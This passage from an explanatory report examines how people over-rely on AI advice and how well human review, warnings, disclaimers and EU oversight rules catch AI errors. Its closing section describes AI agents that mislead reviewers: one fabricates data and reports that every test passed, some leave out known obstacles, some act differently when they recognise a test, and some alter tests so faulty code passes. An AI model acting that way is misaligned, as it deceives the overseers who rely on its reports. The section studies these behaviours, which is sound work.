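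Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured this effect in 21 configurations of eight models, using 61 published cases. They asked each model to diagnose a case, then repeated the request with a clinician's reasoning attached and an instruction to analyse the case independently. When the clinician's list omitted the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and zero for the most resistant configuration, which used Gemini 3 Pro. The models also repeated an average of 32% of the clinician's suggestions that expert raters had judged potentially fatal.

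Software can avoid much of this by hiding the doctor's answer from the model until the model has produced its own. The doctor still commits to an answer first, and the two answers are independent when she compares them.

### Forcing people to think

Asking people for their own answer first is one kind of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they can accept the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) borrowed the idea from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve a similar purpose, and applied it to AI advice. They showed 199 lay people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

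Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, which required them to answer, wait 30 seconds, or click before seeing the suggestion.

| | No AI | Shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

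Forcing designs helped people catch the AI's errors, but on meals where the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people without AI. The designs also barely changed overall accuracy, which implies that they made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that forcing reduced reliance on both correct and wrong suggestions.

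People may dislike forcing designs, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that these designs reduce overreliance. Buçinca and colleagues found that participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64, but the average differences in liking and trust were small and not statistically significant. Participants who liked or trusted their system more performed worse when it was wrong.

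Later results are mixed. Yan's trainee teachers benefited from answering first. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians. A forced step gives people a chance to think, but a busy doctor can still type the first diagnosis that occurs to her, much as programmers click through permission prompts.

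### The source or the explanation?

Many AI products offer an explanation of the answer, links to sources, or both. An explanation is quick to read, but it comes from the same model as the answer and can make a wrong answer convincing, as it did for the medical students. A source is independent evidence if the model has not invented it, but it takes longer to read.

In the fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues, all 208 lay participants could open two source documents in the same window as the AI's verdict. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. Of the participants who saw no explanation, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw one. The explanations evidently replaced some of the reading.

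Adding an explanation did not make people detectably more likely to accept wrong verdicts. They accepted 36% of them without an explanation, 39% with an explanation of the verdict and 32% with an explanation of the uncertainty. The explanations quoted the documents, and some participants said that comparing the two had exposed errors in the AI's reasoning. An explanation that points to a particular passage can help readers check because they can compare it with the source, which they can't do with a free-standing argument.

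Everyone in the study had access to the documents, so it can't show how much the documents reduced overreliance. It does suggest that convenience matters, because only three participants never opened a document, whereas people in the earlier experiment seldom clicked on links to sources. But the tasks differed, and Warren and colleagues asked people to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, which may have encouraged reading.

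The effort of reading also helps account for why explanations sometimes work. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. For a lawyer, an explanation that opens the cited judgment at the relevant paragraph meets that condition, but a page of reasoning about why the case applies probably doesn't if she has to read the whole judgment to test it.

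### Showing confidence and declining to answer

A confidence score could help experts decide what to check more carefully, but people rely on it even when it doesn't predict accuracy. Warren and colleagues chose claims so that the AI's certainty was unrelated to whether it was right. Participants still accepted 63% of its high-certainty verdicts and 47% of its low-certainty ones.

A system can go further and withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. This removes some bad advice, but it can also change how people treat the advice that remains. In the personal finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, one group's AI declined to advise on two of the first six decisions, while the other group's AI advised on all six. Both groups then received advice on two final decisions.

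The selective AI raised acceptance of the final recommendations among self-rated experts from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among other participants, acceptance was slightly lower with the selective AI (68.1% compared with 73.4%), but that difference could be due to chance. Participants' actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to the selective AI, so the result concerns people who consider themselves experts and may not apply to every qualified professional.

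Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that self-rated experts get a rest from weighing advice when the AI occasionally gives none. These participants reported less mental effort with the selective AI. But in the analysis, reduced effort accounted for only about 2.3 percentage points of the increase in acceptance, so most of the effect remains unexplained. The AI also withheld advice at random and gave only sound advice. A real system would still give some wrong advice, and people might accept more of that too.

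When an AI withholds an answer, people can also be misled about the question it left unanswered. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat hospital patients with breathing failure, which could have up to three causes at once. The AI was wrong about some causes, and for these the researchers showed either its prediction or a message that the model "defers to you".

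| On causes where the AI was usually wrong | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the prediction stopped clinicians from giving extra unneeded treatments, but they missed needed ones as often as when they saw the wrong prediction. They may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had all confirmed that it didn't mean this. In an exploratory comparison, missed treatments increased by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had.

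Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so their system hid every wrong one. A system in clinical use would have to estimate which predictions were wrong, and would show some of them. The clinicians also always did the cases without AI first, so fatigue may account for part of the difference.

### Who is responsible for the answer

Doctors and lawyers are already responsible for AI-assisted work, and some employers may hope that reminding them of this will make them check the AI's output. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026), Liu and Wu randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians in China to four groups and analysed the 96 who passed attention checks. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2 after each diagnosis, and could revise the diagnosis if the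 advice differed from it.

| What the physicians learned about responsibility | Final diagnoses correct |
|---|---|
| No statement (control) | 59.2% |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| The physician and the AI's developers share it equally | 49.6% |
| Responsibility cues when the physician and the AI disagree | 71.7% |

The cues at disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 points. Telling physicians they were fully responsible made no detectable difference, though an effect of up to nine points in either direction remains possible. Physicians under equal responsibility scored lower than the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = .07).

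Shared responsibility could make people less careful, but Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible the physicians felt. Physicians in the equal-responsibility and cue groups revised their diagnoses at similar rates, both higher than in the control group, yet the cue group finished 22 points ahead of the equal-responsibility group. The difference must come mostly from which diagnoses they changed and what they changed them to, and it isn't clear from the experiment why a cue would improve that choice. Each group had only 24 physicians, so the result needs repeating before a hospital relies on it. Frequent cues could also lose their effect as doctors get used to them.

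### A review screen for a drug interaction

Suppose a doctor prescribes clarithromycin, an antibiotic, to a patient who takes simvastatin for cholesterol. The antibiotic can raise simvastatin levels in the blood enough to damage muscle. A review screen could combine these designs as follows.

| Step | What the screen does | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shows the prescription, current medicines and relevant test results, and asks the doctor whether to prescribe, change or stop a medicine | Yan: 1.9 times the odds of a right answer when advice was wrong |
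| 2 | Sends the record to the AI without the doctor's answer | Lopez and colleagues: a clinician's wrong reasoning made models less accurate |
| 3 | Shows the AI's answer beside the passage on clarithromycin from simvastatin's official label, with any longer explanation behind a click | Warren and colleagues: more people opened all the evidence when they had no explanation |
| 4 | If the answers differ, reminds the doctor that the decision is hers and asks her to confirm or change it | Liu and Wu: 71.7% correct with cues at disagreement, 59.2% without |
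| 5 | Marks any medicine the AI could not assess as "not checked" and opens its label | Jabbour and colleagues: missed treatments rose from 31% to 42% when the AI deferred |

The last step has the weakest support. The clinicians in Jabbour's study already had to assess every condition themselves, so a blank to fill in was not enough. Nobody has tested whether opening the label would be enough, and nobody has tested the five steps together.

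The first step takes the most time. If a doctor writes 60 prescriptions a day and each answer takes ten seconds, she loses ten minutes a day and will probably start clicking "prescribe" without thinking. The hospital could require a first answer only for medicines whose interactions can do serious harm, and show other warnings immediately. Showing warnings immediately also makes sense if the AI is much better than doctors at spotting routine interactions, since deferring to it would usually help the patient.

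The reminder in step 4 never appears if the doctor and the AI make the same mistake. Such shared mistakes may not be rare, since physicians in the Madrid consultations often made the same mistake as the AI without seeing its suggestion. So the screen should open the label passage even when the two answers agree.

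## Do disclaimers, warnings and training change behaviour?

General notices such as "AI can make mistakes" cost almost nothing to add, unlike a redesigned review screen, but in experiments they have had weak and inconsistent effects on what people accept. Organisations also require staff to verify AI output and train them on its limits, though experimental results for training are mixed. Warnings about a particular item look more useful, but researchers have tested them less, and mostly on students and crowd workers.

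### What each measure needs in order to work

A standing notice is the same text shown beside every answer. A specific warning concerns one output or part of it, such as a dose or a citation. Courts, regulators and employers set professional rules that require verification, usually with a penalty for breaking them. Training teaches people, before they rely on AI, how it fails.

Disclaimers, warnings and training change what an expert checks only if she notices them, believes they apply to the output in front of her, knows which item to check and has time to check it.

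| Measure | Will she notice it? | Will she believe it applies? | Will she know what to check? | Will she have time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing notice | At first, but less after many repetitions | Perhaps not, since it also appears beside right answers | No | No more than before |
| Specific warning | Probably, if it appears only occasionally | If earlier warnings were mostly right | Yes | More likely, with fewer items to check |
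| Rule to verify | Only if she knows that someone used AI | If she expects a penalty | Only if the rule names the checks | Only if her employer allows for it |
| Training | Only if she remembers it | If the examples resembled her own work | If it covered where the tool fails | No more than before |

Disclaimers, warnings and training can make people doubt an answer without getting them to check it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on wrong answers from chatbots and found that nearly all measured reliance, but few directly measured doubt or checking. When a warning fails in such an experiment, it's often unclear whether people ignored it, doubted the answer but didn't check, or checked and missed the error. The Washington lawyer who disregarded a research product's warning had apparently noticed it, but had never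 had a problem with the product.

### Standing notices

Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues in which medical students made diagnoses with advice from ChatGPT. The warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not detectably change how the students used the advice.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had a more encouraging result in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. They asked 400 American crowd workers to answer two difficult logic questions from the law school admission test (LSAT) and to estimate the contents of jars in two photographs. Participants answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made the LSAT advice wrong about half the time.

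One group saw AI advice that ended with a reminder to verify it. Another group saw advice with the model's low-confidence words highlighted in red or pink. A third group saw advice that gave reasons for an answer without stating it. The table covers LSAT questions on which the participant's first answer differed from the AI's.

| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Answer implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
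| Accepted wrong advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Rejected right advice | 34% | 29% | 48% | 42% |

The disclaimer reduced overreliance by 12 percentage points, a borderline result (P = .05), with no sign that people used less of the right advice. Highlighting reduced overreliance by 18 points but seemed to increase underreliance by 14, although that increase could be due to chance (P = .1). If the increase is real, highlighting could do more harm than good with an accurate model. For example, if a person disagreed with an AI 100 times and the AI was right 90 times, highlighting would lead her to reject about two more wrong answers and 13 more right ones.

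In the jar task, the disclaimer seemed to make people more cautious about all advice. When the AI's number was no better than their own estimate, they adopted it almost completely in 21% of cases with the disclaimer and 32% without it. When the AI's number was better, the figures were 39% and 47%, though this second difference could be due to chance. The disclaimer made no significant difference to final accuracy on either task.

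These participants were in a good position to heed a disclaimer. They had already worked out their own answers, and half finished the whole session in under ten minutes, so they had little time to get used to the reminder. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore repeated warnings. A lawyer who sees the same disclaimer under every answer for a year may not respond the same way.

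A warning can also lower people's trust in an AI without clearly reducing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner identifying the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong slightly lowered their trust, but did not reliably change how right they thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. The warning may still have had a small benefit, and the study tested flattery about personal conflicts rather than false statements in a memo.

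Asking people whether a disclaimer affected them is a poor way to find out. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a school student's survey of 52 people, asked participants to rate how much the disclaimer on each text had influenced them. The average rating was 3.12 out of 5 for texts that had no disclaimer, and between 3.23 and 3.40 for texts that had one. Some participants took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one said it increased their confidence in the information.

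### Doubt about a particular answer

Expressions of doubt within an AI's answer can reduce reliance on wrong answers. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which people were less likely to rely on wrong answers that contained phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", though the effect depended on the wording. Steyvers and colleagues found that such phrases help people tell right answers from wrong ones when the phrases match the model's internal confidence. If a model hedges every answer, its hedges are no more useful than a general disclaimer.

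Highlighting has a related weakness. The colours in Bo's experiment marked words the model had given a low probability, but a word can get a low probability just because the same fact could be phrased in other ways. Readers who didn't know this may have taken a marked word as a sign that the claim was doubtful.

Descriptions of where a system tends to fail look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite work by Cabrera and colleagues in which such descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. For example, a lawyer might be told that a legal research tool often misses later decisions overturning a case, and would then know to check for them in any memo the tool produces.

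### Why fewer medical disclaimers need not mean less safety

Chatbots' answers to medical questions include disclaimers less often than they used to. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models from 2022 to 2025 and counted the answers that explicitly stated the model was not a doctor. The share was 26.3% for the only 2022 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The average fell to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models.

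The study also reports that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for questions about medical images. But its results for individual models imply an average of about 10% in 2025, because Gemini 2.0 Flash still included disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type.

Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis (2026) looked for such advice in 908 answers that four models gave in July 2025 to patients' questions about undiagnosed symptoms. In 97% of the answers, the model indicated that the patient should consult a professional, and the advice was more pressing when the case was more urgent. Both studies tested Grok 3. Sharma found no disclaimers in its answers to medical questions, while Reis found that 89% of its answers explicitly or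 urgently referred the patient to a professional. The studies differed both in the questions they used and in what they counted. Both reached the models through developers' interfaces, so they would have missed any standing notice on a chatbot's website.

Neither study measured what readers did. The protection lost by removing disclaimers depends on how often they appeared and how much each one changed behaviour. If a disclaimer reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 12 points, as it did on the LSAT questions in Bo's study, putting one on 26.3% of answers would have reduced acceptance by about three points overall. If readers ignored disclaimers, as the medical students in Kıyak's study apparently did, removing them made no difference.

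The old disclaimers were also badly placed. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a wrong answer can directly injure someone. Patients may still have lost a useful reminder. A doctor already knows that a chatbot has no medical licence, and would gain more from a warning that its answer did not account for the patient's kidney function.

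### Rules to verify

A rule backed by a penalty gives professionals a reason to check AI output even when they trust the tool. But a general rule, such as the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, leaves them to decide what to check.

Organisations can't count on a disclaimer to remove their responsibility for what their AI tells people. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

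There is little direct evidence on whether rules make people check more. In Liu and Wu's experiment, telling physicians that they were fully responsible did not detectably change their accuracy. A rule that requires visible proof of checking may work better, because a supervisor can see at once if someone has skipped the check. One example is the Texas lawyer's demand for a marked printout of every cited case.

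### Does knowledge protect people?

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned some high-school seniors to read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT recommendations that were wrong half the time. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations, and reading the text did not reduce this share. The text may have made students ignore more of the correct recommendations, according to a summary from the University of Warwick.

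Practice may work better than reading. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop with practice helped 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 answer science questions and judge whether the AI's answers were correct. However, the pupils' age and task differed too. Longer training doesn't always prevent people from being misled, as the physicians in Qazi's trial were after a 20-hour course. Familiarity with AI may even make people overconfident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which AI-literate users overestimated their performance more than others did.

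Knowing the subject helps somewhat. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and lay people made decisions about tutoring. When they saw a wrong AI label, tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and lay people 75.5%. People without AI suggestions also made mistakes on the same questions, but significantly fewer. When the AI gave written reasoning, tutors no longer had a significant advantage over lay people.

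People who know AI is fallible still have to decide whether each item is worth checking. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible* (2026), a study from City St George's, University of London, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha observed 16 academic researchers, mostly PhD students. Each spent 30 minutes using a chatbot for a research task of their own while thinking aloud. The participants did not know the study was about verification.

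Nine participants said they did not trust language models but used them because they were useful. Six noticed inaccuracies and accepted them without further checks, sometimes for good reason. One saw that a summary named the wrong version of an AI model and decided the error didn't matter, but wanted to check where the paper's data came from, which was central to the task. Six put off checking until they needed the information for their research, and Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that this moment may never come. Another participant, who had received false quotations before, checked one quotation, found its words in the source and skipped the next two.

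Participants often checked a summary if it clashed with what they remembered of a paper, but accepted summaries of papers that were new to them. They were therefore least likely to check when they were least able to spot an error unaided. The sample was small, and the study probably missed many skipped checks because thinking aloud doesn't capture those that people never considered making.

### A fabricated reference and 4,046 more

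Maxim Topaz, who leads a Columbia University team that develops AI for health care, used an AI tool to polish a paper's grammar and formatting, and the tool inserted a fabricated reference (Bove, 2026, *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*). He found out a few weeks after submission, when the journal asked about the reference. "I'm an AI researcher. I know about hallucinations," he told Bove. But he had not asked the tool for references, so knowing that AI invents them gave him no obvious reason to check for a new one.

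Topaz and his colleagues then audited biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), they found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, or about one in 24,000, spread across 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

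The timing of the rise fits the spread of AI writing tools, but the audit could not determine the cause, according to Practical Neurology. Other possible causes are deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts.

The audit counted only fabricated references that had got past authors, reviewers and editors, so it cannot measure how often checks succeed. It could not include the one that the journal caught in Topaz's own paper, or any that authors deleted before submission. Nobody knows how many fabricated references the authors' drafts contained. Checks would have stopped about 60% of them if there had been 10,000, and 99% if there had been 400,000.

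Even the count of failures is approximate. The audit's software had a precision of 91%, so about one in eleven of the references it flagged as fabricated may have been real. The researchers did not estimate how many fabricated references the software missed, and they excluded references without an identifier from PubMed, a large medical database.

A commentary published with the audit called on authors to take responsibility for every reference. But CIDRAP reports that about one in four references in medical journals contains an error, so authors evidently don't check them all. Topaz's team recommended that publishers run automated checks on manuscripts before peer review, which would give authors specific warnings while they could still correct the paper.

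### Two notices on the same memo

Suppose a legal memo has 30 citations, two of them invented. The lawyer reviewing it has half an hour, which is enough time to look up and read three of the cases. One version of the memo carries the notice "AI can make mistakes". The other marks the two invented citations and carries the notice "these two citations were not found in the database".

| | "AI can make mistakes" | "These two citations were not found in the database" |
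|---|---|---|
| Citations she has reason to check first | None in particular | 2 |
| Chance that she looks up at least one invented case | 19%, if she picks three at random | 100%, if she acts on the notice |
| Chance that she reads one particular real case | 10% | 3.6% |

With the specific notice, she can deal with both invented cases in 20 minutes. She can also check whether the notice is right by searching for the citations. These numbers are an illustration, and none of the experiments compared the two notices among practising lawyers.

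A flagged citation can still be genuine, for example if the decision is very recent or the memo has a typo in the volume number. If genuine citations are flagged often, a lawyer may start dismissing the warnings. She may also reject a good authority because the software failed to find it, which would be underreliance.

The last row of the table shows a less obvious drawback of the specific notice. If the memo misdescribes one of the real cases, she is less likely to discover it with this notice, because she has time left to check only one of the other 28. She may even assume that those 28 are sound, as some clinicians seemed to assume that a patient didn't have a condition when an AI withheld its prediction. The notice should therefore also say that nobody has checked whether the other 28 cases support the memo's argument, and that the database search confirmed only that they exist.

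## How much protection does human review of AI provide?

A lawyer with half an hour and 30 citations to check will miss some errors, but her client is still better off than if nobody had checked them. An organisation can rely on imperfect review if it knows roughly how many errors remain. That number depends on how often the AI is wrong, how much work the reviewer gets and how carefully she reads.

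### Counting the errors that get through

The average number of errors that get past a reviewer is:

outputs × AI's error rate × reviewer's miss rate

The miss rate is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer accepts. The table shows three invented cases.

| | Outputs | AI errors | Miss rate | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker AI (5% wrong) | 1,000 | 50 | 20% | 40 | 10 |
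| Better AI (1% wrong) | 1,000 | 10 | 60% | 4 | 6 |
| Better AI, five times the volume | 5,000 | 50 | 60% | 20 | 30 |

At the same volume, the system is safer with the better AI, because six errors get through instead of ten. But review contributes much less to that safety, because reviewers catch only four of the better AI's ten errors. If each review takes six minutes, the organisation spends 100 hours on review with either AI, and catches 40 errors from the weaker one but only four from the better one.

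A better AI doesn't always make up for weaker review. If the error rate had fallen only to 3% while the miss rate rose to 60%, 18 errors per 1,000 outputs would have got through. But at an error rate of 1%, 1,000 outputs contain only ten errors, so even if reviewers approved everything unread, no more errors would get through than with the weaker AI.

At five times the volume, 30 errors get through, although each output is still less likely to be wrong than with the weaker AI. Whether people are worse off depends on what the extra 4,000 outputs replaced. If staff used to do that work by hand and got 2% of it wrong, they made 80 errors. If nobody did it before, the AI has added errors.

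The formula weights all errors equally, so six fatal doses count for less than ten typing mistakes. It also leaves out the errors that reviewers introduce. A reviewer who catches four of the better AI's ten errors but wrongly overrules 1% of its 990 correct answers leaves about 16 errors, six more than with no review.

### Why a better AI can raise the miss rate

When an organisation buys a better AI, the miss rate will probably rise, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Breast radiologists, for example, missed a larger share of cancers in ordinary screening, where cancers are rare. An organisation that measures the two rates separately therefore can't assume that the miss rate it measured with the old AI will hold for the new one.

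The remaining errors may also be harder to find. Suppose 40 of the weaker AI's 50 errors are obvious and 10 are subtle, and the reviewer misses 5% of the obvious ones and 80% of the subtle ones. She lets through 2 obvious errors and 8 subtle ones, or 20% of the total. If a new model makes only the 10 subtle errors, she still lets through 8. Her miss rate has risen from 20% to 80%, although she reads as well as before.

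The protection also depends on how many outputs reviewers have to check. Reviewers with 100 hours can spend six minutes on each of 1,000 outputs, but only 72 seconds on each of 5,000. If having less time raised their miss rate from 60% to 80%, they would miss 40 of every 50 errors instead of 30.

The AI and the reviewer may also make mistakes on the same cases. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 cases are easy and 100 are hard. The AI gets 9 easy cases and 41 hard cases wrong, and the reviewer misses 10% of errors in easy cases and 70% in hard ones. A hospital that tested her with errors spread evenly over all the cases would measure a miss rate of 16% and expect 8 of the AI's 50 errors to get through. About 30 would get through, because most of the AI's errors are in the cases she finds hardest. The formula is accurate only if the miss rate is measured on the errors that this AI makes in this kind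 of work.

### What EU law expects of reviewers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems acting as safety components of regulated products, and systems used in areas such as education, asylum and criminal justice. Many medical devices fall under the product rules, but the drafting tools that lawyers and programmers use generally do not count as high-risk.

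Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. The company that develops a system must enable reviewers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias.

These duties do not apply yet. Under the amending law of 8 July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they start on 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and on 2 August 2028 for those covered by product rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the duties were postponed partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

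Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and they know of no earlier EU law that names one. The Act requires awareness of the bias, but they doubt that this duty will achieve much, because it doesn't directly regulate the risk. The duty also falls on the provider, while much of the bias arises at the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign competent people to oversight, but the provider can't control how many cases each of them gets in an hour. Enforcement will also be difficult, since a regulator would have to show that a reviewer deferred to the machine, often without knowing the right decision.

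Experiments support these doubts. Students in Skitka's experiment knew that their automated aid was fallible but still followed its wrong instructions, and physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the missing technical standards refer to current research on automation bias. A standard could then require a measured rate of missed errors, which would be easier to enforce than a requirement about the reviewer's state of mind.

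For some systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 also requires two competent people to verify each match separately, with exceptions for police and border control. If each of them missed 60% of errors independently, only 36% would get past both. But the second person adds nothing if the errors that one misses are too subtle for either of them, or if each approves a match because the other is also checking it.

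### When review makes a flawed system look acceptable

A promise of human review can persuade people to accept a system they would otherwise reject. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes the economics researcher Johannes Walter as saying that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people can't reliably provide any of the protection these policies assume. London police officers, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release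 defendants, which increased detention, and they were harsher towards Black defendants when they did so.

Green also argues that if review doesn't work, requiring it does harm, because it reassures the public about unsafe systems. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court had concerns about the score's accuracy and fairness, but accepted its use because judges could overrule it. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because a score can't improve sentencing unless it changes some sentences. He thinks that if policymakers trust an algorithm only when people overrule it often, they should improve it or stop using it.

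Most of Green's evidence concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. A judge can't look up the answer, and Green notes that assessing an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. His argument is less convincing for work that a reviewer can compare with a source, since checking a citation is much easier than writing the brief it appears in. The argument applies well to a doubtful diagnosis or the claim that a draft has left nothing out. Green mentions a counterexample, in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and he accepts that better-designed review might help. He wants agencies to produce evidence that review works before they adopt a system that depends on it.

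### Blame without control

Green also worries that reviewers take the blame for their superiors' decisions. When Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators and disciplined them. But the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. If that figure applies to its matches, 100 matches would include 96 false ones. Officers who caught 90% of the false matches would still be left with about ten false matches and at most four true ones. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

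Professionals differ in how much control they have. The Delaware lawyer in *Leiske* chose the tool, signed the brief and could have opened the cases, so it was reasonable to hold him responsible. At the software company, each reviewer's load doubled after management set a productivity target, so it would be less reasonable to blame one reviewer for a bug. It would also be less reasonable for a hospital to give a doctor 72 seconds per case and then hold her to the standard of someone with six minutes.

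Making a reviewer responsible for AI output also adds little safety if she has no control over it. The threat of a penalty can make her more careful only if she has the time, evidence and authority to act on her doubts.

### Does adding a person improve the result?

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The losses came mainly from tasks in which people chose between options. Results were better for tasks in which people created something,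 although few of the experiments involved such tasks.

The AI systems in those experiments are now old. Current ones outperform people on more tasks, so adding a person probably now lowers accuracy on more decisions. In the more recent trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone also scored higher than the physicians who used it, whether the AI or the physician answered first. The reviewers could still have been useful, because a physician can correct some of the AI's serious errors but lose more points by changing answers that were right.

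Human review also has benefits that a comparison of average scores leaves out. A reviewer may have information that the AI lacks, such as how ill the patient looks, and she can notice a repeated fault. Suppose an AI misreads one laboratory's units and gets 200 doses wrong. A reviewer who misses 90% of such errors would still almost certainly notice at least one, if her chance of catching each error were independent of the others. If she reports it and someone investigates, the hospital can correct all 200. Under the formula for errors that get through, her review would stop only 20.

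Patients and clients may also want someone who can explain a decision and reconsider it. That is a good reason to keep a person involved even if she catches few errors, but the organisation then needs some other protection against the errors she misses.

### What reviewers of AI agents have to catch

A reviewer can check a false citation because it appears on the page, but an AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps and then reports on it, can also mislead a reviewer by leaving something out. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to test a program on last year's customer records. The agent can't open the file, so it makes up some records, tests the program on them and reports that every test passed. Every sentence in the report may be true, and the programmer could read it carefully without learning that the agent never used the real records.

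OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on two models released in November, covers such behaviour in a section on "blocker deception". According to the report's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both models did about as well as their predecessor on most tests of whether they behave as intended, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

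Results from such tests may not carry over to ordinary work. The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the stronger of the two models, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than its predecessor did. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, reviewers will face more omissions than the test results suggest. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time, and so takes the similar scores as a sign that alignment is losing ground.

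An agent may also cheat, for instance by changing a test so that faulty code passes it. Suppose one model cheats in 1% of runs and another in 60%. In 1,000 runs, the first would cheat ten times and the second 600 times, so reviewers would have to catch more than 98% of the second model's cheating to leave only ten cases undetected. Few human reviewers in any of the experiments came close to that. If models differ this much, an organisation's choice of model can matter more than how carefully its staff review the work.

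### Will reviewers stay able to check?

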